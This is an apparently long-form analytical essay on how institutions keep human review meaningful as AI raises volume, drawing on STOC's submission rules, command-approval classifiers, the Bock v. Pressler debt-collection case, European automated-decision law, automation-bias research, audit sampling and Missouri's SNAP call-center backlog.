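The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if they did nothing. Submissions to another conference, ICLR, had already risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

STOC was concerned about more than errors. In explaining the new rules, it accepted that AI can help people solve important open problems without understanding them. Such people might have a correct proof but be unable to answer basic questions about it at the conference.

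The STOC organizers limited each author to five submissions and required authors' names on the papers, which they post publicly. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. Reviewers may also use AI without breaching confidentiality, because the papers are public. Under the call for papers, people remain responsible for every review and decision.

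STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, just over twice the earlier level, though fewer may be under review because STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. SODA and ITCS, two related conferences with earlier deadlines, had grown by 50% and 66%, so there is no sign yet that the rules kept numbers down. Few researchers write more than five papers for one conference, and the limit doesn't restrict thousands of people from submitting one each.

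A signature takes a second, but the video requires an author to prepare and record a talk for each paper, so the work grows with the number of submissions. The video also gives reviewers some evidence of what the author understands. New York's foreclosure rule similarly added work to each case by requiring the lender's lawyer to contact the client about it.

The committee has 99 members, or about 17 papers per member. Watching every video once would take about seven hours per member, not counting the time to read proofs. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors can't know whether anyone will watch their talk, which may be enough to deter some from submitting work they can't explain.

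Anonymous review makes it harder to favor well-known researchers, and requiring names removes that protection. STOC required them so that authors would stand behind their work and so that it could more easily find reviewers without conflicts of interest. It describes all the rules as experiments.

CVPR, a computer vision conference, has tied its submission limit to the supply of reviewers. An author may submit up to 25 papers, but only one of them may lack an author with the publication record needed to review for the conference. The rule puts more of the burden on people who can share the reviewing, but it limits newcomers without an experienced co-author to one paper.

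### What each response gives up

AI checking increases the capacity for review, and it doesn't tire over a long session as the testers did. However, review becomes less independent, at least when the same model writes and checks the work, and people lose some of the understanding they used to gain by reading each other's code. An organization can restore some independence by checking the work with another company's model, but that would not help an engineer who has to repair a program that nobody has read.

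Asking people to approve less often leaves them more time for the cases they do see. The safety of the rest depends on how well the classifier judges risk. If it mistakes a dangerous change for a routine one, the change may take effect before anyone has looked at it. This is still an improvement when the old approvals were mostly reflexive. Out of 100 dangerous commands like those in Anthropic's experiment, the testers would have let through about 86 and the classifier 11. But for a developer who had read every prompt carefully, switching to the classifier could reduce safety.

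Limits on submissions keep human judgment in place, but they delay or exclude some good work along with the bad. Reviewers also still have to check the submissions that the limits allow. Even with its cap, arXiv had more papers to screen in October than in September.

An institution's choice also depends on who benefits from the volume. arXiv and STOC can turn away papers without losing much, whereas Anthropic wants the code that its engineers and Claude produce, and a cap would slow the company down. But faulty code can break Anthropic's own products, so it has more reason to look for errors than an insurer has to look for wrongful denials. Auto mode puts more of the risk on customers, whose files are at stake when the classifier is wrong, though they can still switch back to approving each action themselves.

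## What makes human review more than a signature

A developer who approves commands without reading them mostly risks their own files, but when a lawyer or an official approves something unread, someone else can lose money or a benefit. The law therefore sometimes requires a real review, though it is often vague about how much the reviewer has to do. In one American debt-collection case, the evidence was unusually precise because a computer had recorded how long the lawyer looked at the file.

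### Four seconds on a lawsuit

Daniel Bock owed money on a credit card. Midland Funding bought the debt and hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler & Pressler, which sued him in October 2011 for $8,124.55. Bock settled for $3,000, but he also sued the law firm, arguing that no lawyer had properly reviewed the case against him. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, Judge McNulty (2014) described how the firm prepared its lawsuits:

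1. Midland sent the firm basic data, such as the borrower's name, address and balance.
2. Software and employees who were not lawyers looked for missing data, bankruptcies, deaths and other problems.
3. The employees merged the data into a standard complaint and put it in an electronic queue.
4. Ralph Gulko, the lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints, compared the complaint on one monitor with the data on another. If they matched and he saw no warnings, he typed "GD", for "good".

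Gulko had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting ten. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400.

Gulko could have spent about 43 seconds on each of the 673 complaints in an eight-hour day. At four seconds each, they would have taken only 45 minutes, so the number of cases does not fully explain his speed. The task the firm had given him took only a few seconds. He could catch a mismatch between the complaint and Midland's data, but not a mistake in the data. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document transferring the debt to Midland, although the firm began the complaint by stating that Midland owned the account.

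The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans misleading statements by debt collectors. Appeals courts had already held that a collection letter from a lawyer is misleading if no lawyer was meaningfully involved in sending it. McNulty applied the same reasoning to lawsuits. A signed complaint is misleading, he held, unless the lawyer has

- drafted it or reviewed it carefully, and
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim.

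The firm objected that nothing in its complaint was false. McNulty called this a red herring, because the complaint falsely implied that a lawyer had assessed the case. He did not object to automation itself, writing that the act does not "mandate drudgery or enshrine outmoded business methods". If Gulko had learned in some other way what the card agreement and the transfer said, the four seconds might have mattered less. An earlier New York ruling had required lawyers to read the credit agreement and the client's own file, but McNulty chose a more general test and left the details to later cases.

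### What happened to the ruling

Bock received $1,000, the most the act allows one person without proof of financial loss. Spending 15 minutes on each of that day's 673 complaints would have taken 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 lawyers. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, that review would have cost almost $17,000, so paying an occasional $1,000 award would still be cheaper than reviewing complaints carefully.

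The firm appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission supported Bock, according to the CFPB's *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that people suing in federal court need a concrete injury, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) raised this issue on the appeals court's own initiative. The court set the judgment aside and sent the case back without deciding whether four seconds was enough. In a second opinion, also called *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, McNulty (2017) found that the act gives people a substantive right not to be deceived, and reinstated the judgment.

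The CFPB had meanwhile taken action against the firm over hundreds of thousands of lawsuits filed between 2009 and 2014. It found that lawyers had generally spent less than a few minutes on each, and sometimes less than 30 seconds. The firm and two partners agreed to pay $1 million. They also had to obtain and review documents showing that each debt was accurate and enforceable, and keep electronic records of their compliance. It is easier for an inspector to check whether a file contains those documents than to judge whether a lawyer was "meaningfully" involved.

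The CFPB later proposed a general definition, under which a lawyer who personally reviewed the supporting information and concluded that the claim was justified would have met the requirement. Consumer advocates called this too lenient. The industry questioned the agency's authority and predicted more lawsuits. The CFPB dropped the definition in 2020, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's final collections rule* (2020), but said it still believed the requirement was legally sound.

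Courts have not set a minimum review time either. In *Felberbaum v. Mandarich Law Group, LLP* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled for a law firm whose lawyer may have spent less than a minute on an account before sending a collection letter. The lawyer had sworn to which documents he reviewed and what he concluded from them, including that his client owned the account and that no bankruptcy prevented collection. The ruling does not bind later courts, and a letter is less serious than a lawsuit, but the case shows how much can depend on the lawyer's own description of the review. In Bock's case, by contrast, the lawyer admitted looking at little beyond the summary data, and the computer log confirmed how brief his review was.

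### "Solely automated" in Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. The article does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a lender's employee passes on the result, but the court did not specify how heavily the lender must rely on it.

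Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count. The Act itself does not specify how long a reviewer must spend, what they must read or how free they must be to disagree. It also relaxed the old restrictions so that, outside sensitive categories of data, organizations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them, let people respond and provide human intervention on request.

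Under both laws, an organization has fewer duties once a human is sufficiently involved. If a regulator accepts a token review as meaningful, the affected person may lose the right to demand a real one. In American debt collection, by contrast, a token review is itself a violation.

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI, such as credit-scoring systems, to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own check or other evidence should raise doubt. The article doesn't set a share of errors they must catch, but when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately.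 These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit and welfare decisions.

None of these tests determines which cases most need a human. Those where the software's prediction is uncertain are an obvious choice. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling them under British law. With "selective abstention", the reviewer decides without seeing the prediction, while with "selective friction", the reviewer sees it with a yellow warning flag.

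Both designs need a cutoff. The researchers measure uncertainty as entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated probability of an outcome, such as a borrower repaying. H is zero when p is 0% or 100%, and one when p is 50%. With a cutoff of 0.8, the system would treat a 70% estimate as uncertain (H = 0.88), but not a 90% estimate (H = 0.47).

Groups with little past data tend to get more uncertain predictions. Under abstention, their members would more often face a slower, unaided decision, which the researchers argue could be unlawful discrimination. They prefer friction on legal grounds, but say it is unclear whether the flags improve decisions. Neither design helps someone when the model is confident but wrong about them, because that prediction has no flag.

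### How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with the help of what they thought was an AI system. After ten cases with correct suggestions, the radiologists saw 40 more, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. The least experienced group rated about 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group was misled less often, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

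Explanations may not solve the problem. In some studies reviewed by Sargeant and colleagues, people accepted a model's advice more often when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct.

Nearly a third of the suggestions in the radiology test were wrong. Real systems may make far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task much like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

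Suppose the same miss rates applied to a reviewer of 10,000 files. If 10% of the files were wrong, the reviewer would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors. If a better system cut the error rate to 1%, the reviewer would miss 30 of 100. Fewer people would suffer from a mistake, but the reviewer would be almost twice as likely to overlook the error in any given person's file. Reading a file differs from searching an image, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

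Heavy workloads further weaken human review. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and Gulko had hundreds of complaints to judge every day.

### Measuring a review

An institution can find out whether its reviewers are checking anything, and four methods are fairly simple.

**Minimum review time.** Software can record how long a file was open and which documents the reviewer viewed. A five-minute minimum would limit one person to 96 files in an eight-hour day, so the institution would have to hire more people or slow down. But a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, and a simple case may not need five minutes. The recorded time is more useful as a warning sign than as a required minimum. Nobody can read a card agreement in four seconds, so a log like Gulko's should prompt a closer look.

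An institution can test its reviewers by planting false files that resemble real ones and counting how many they catch. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%. If they also found 35 real errors, there were probably about 50 in total, and about 15 got through. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the number of real errors that got through could be from about 5 to 41.

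The estimate works only if planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Axon's software can add sentences about squirrel spies to a police report, which are much easier to spot. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. Somebody has to remove every planted file before it affects a real person.

If reviewers must explain themselves only when they overrule the software, agreeing is easier. An institution could also require reviewers who agree to give a reason that cites a fact from the file that the software's summary doesn't include. A doctor reviewing an insurance denial would then need to open the patient's records, a step that Cigna's PxDx system reportedly let doctors skip. Reviewers may start pasting in stock reasons or having a chatbot write them, so someone would need to check a sample against the files.

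**Random audits.** An independent team rechecks a random sample of finished cases in depth. If 1% of files are wrong, the probability that a sample of n files contains at least one wrong file is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For n = 300, that is about 95%. A sample of 300 files is enough whether the program handles 100,000 cases or ten million. This assumes the auditors recognize every error. If they catch only 70%, the chance of finding one falls to 88%, and they need about 430 files to get back to 95%.

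An audit like this can reveal a problem, but it doesn't protect each person. In a program with 100,000 files, 1,000 would be wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. The other 997 people would still have the wrong result. To help them, the institution would have to work out what caused the three errors and reopen every case with the same cause. If the errors had unrelated causes, such as a mistyped number and a lost payslip, it might have no way to find the rest without rereading the files. People therefore need a way to challenge their own result.

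### When nobody answers the phone

A right to talk to a human doesn't help people who can't reach one. In Missouri, people applying for food benefits under the federal SNAP program must complete an interview within 30 days of applying, usually by calling the state's call center. A federal court ruled in *Holmes v. Knodell* that the state was denying applicants due process because the call center was so congested.

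*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) uses court documents from the case to build a mathematical model of the call center. Nearly half of the state's denials were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, rather than ineligibility. Some applicants had called ten or twenty times without getting through. Callers hung up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview line. The state had estimated that answering 80% of calls within two minutes would take more than 400 employees working only on calls, but it had 200 to 300, who also had other work.

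The standard formula for staffing a call center, known as Erlang-A, allows for callers who hang up but assumes they do not call back. That may be reasonable for a shop whose customers can go elsewhere. People who need food assistance have no alternative, so they redial, and a long queue generates more calls. In a simplified version, if N people need an interview, a fraction a of all calls ends in a hang-up and everyone who hangs up tries again, the total number of calls is

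N ÷ (1 − a)

At Missouri's rate of 32%, 100 applicants would make about 147 calls. Daw and colleagues also include follow-up calls about missing documents and the interviews that recipients must repeat every 6 to 12 months. They conclude that an agency using the standard formula would hire too few people.

The 30-day deadline then turns the shortage into denials. Suppose 1,000 people a day apply and the staff can interview 700. Applicants drop out of the queue when their time runs out, so it eventually stops growing, and in the long run about 300 people a day lose their application regardless of whether they are eligible. No official decided to reject them and no software applied a wrong rule, so there is no single decision to correct on appeal. The researchers call this "emergent arbitrariness".

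Hiring is one remedy, but the state had trouble keeping the staff it had. In the model, the state could get the same improvement with fewer new employees if it also shortened calls or required people to renew less often. In a field experiment that the researchers cite, Los Angeles let applicants call for an interview when it suited them, and approvals rose by 6%. Missouri also relied on applicants to call in, but the choice of interview system matters less if nobody answers the phone.

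The case also suggests that adding human review can do harm. If the state had responded to complaints about errors by doubling the length of every interview, it would have completed half as many and denied more people because they were not interviewed in time.

### The case for AI in mass adjudication

Missouri's applicants were delayed by a shortage of staff, not by an AI decision. Supporters of AI in government argue that it could relieve this kind of shortage and make officials easier to supervise. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that since the 1880s American agencies have needed expertise to deal with complex problems, but that this expertise makes them harder for courts and the public to understand. Lawmakers and judges responded by adding procedure, which slowed government without making it much easier to understand. One revision of an air-pollution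 limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

AI could let an agency process that many comments, and let a judge or a member of the public question the resulting record at little cost. Caputo proposes three legal rules for this use of AI. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If a change to a system amounted to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. One audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

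The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Daw and colleagues cite, made a good argument for this focus on the whole system. He studied the same disability program that stopped George Eldridge's payments in *Mathews*, and argued that appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors, so fairness depends on managing the system well. Insurance appeals also miss most errors.

Supporters of automation could first point to consistency, since software can apply the same rule to everyone, while two officials may treat the same facts differently. But Robodebt also applied its rule consistently, and the results were wrong for people whose pay varied. A consistent error is easier to detect in an audit and can be corrected for everyone at once, as the Australian government eventually did by canceling the debts. The correction took years, partly because officials withheld legal advice, so an audit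 would have needed to reach someone willing and able to stop the scheme.

AI could also write every applicant an individual explanation, which few agencies have the staff to do by hand. The explanation would help most if it included facts the person could dispute, rather than just a fluent summary of the rules. A Robodebt recipient who read "we assumed you earned $1,000 in each of these fortnights" could have spotted the mistake immediately. An explanation written afterwards by a separate model may not describe how the decision was made, so the agency would have to generate it from the data and rule it had actually used.

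Abiri (2026) adds in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accurate decisions may not be enough for people to accept them. People also want to know who made the rules, to get reasons they can follow and to have "a credible second look". Abiri suggests publishing deadlines for that second look and letting reviewers fix the rule as well as the individual result. People can accept a wrong decision if it is politely worded, so their acceptance doesn't prove it was fair. But a second look would also help the 997 people whom the audit missed, if they could reach a reviewer with enough time to do it.

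Caputo's deference rule could make this harder. A court might accept an audit showing 99% accuracy as a reason not to examine the system closely, even when the person before the court is among the 1% whose cases the system got wrong. One solution would be for courts to defer to the audit on whether an agency may use the system, but not on whether the system got a particular person's facts right.

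The effect would depend largely on how the agency used the time it saved. In the invented example of 1,000 applications and 700 interviews a day, software that filled in forms and checked documents before each interview could close the gap by making interviews 30% shorter. A person would still conduct each interview, and about 300 more applicants a day would get one. If the agency cut its staff by 30% instead, the queue would be as long as before.
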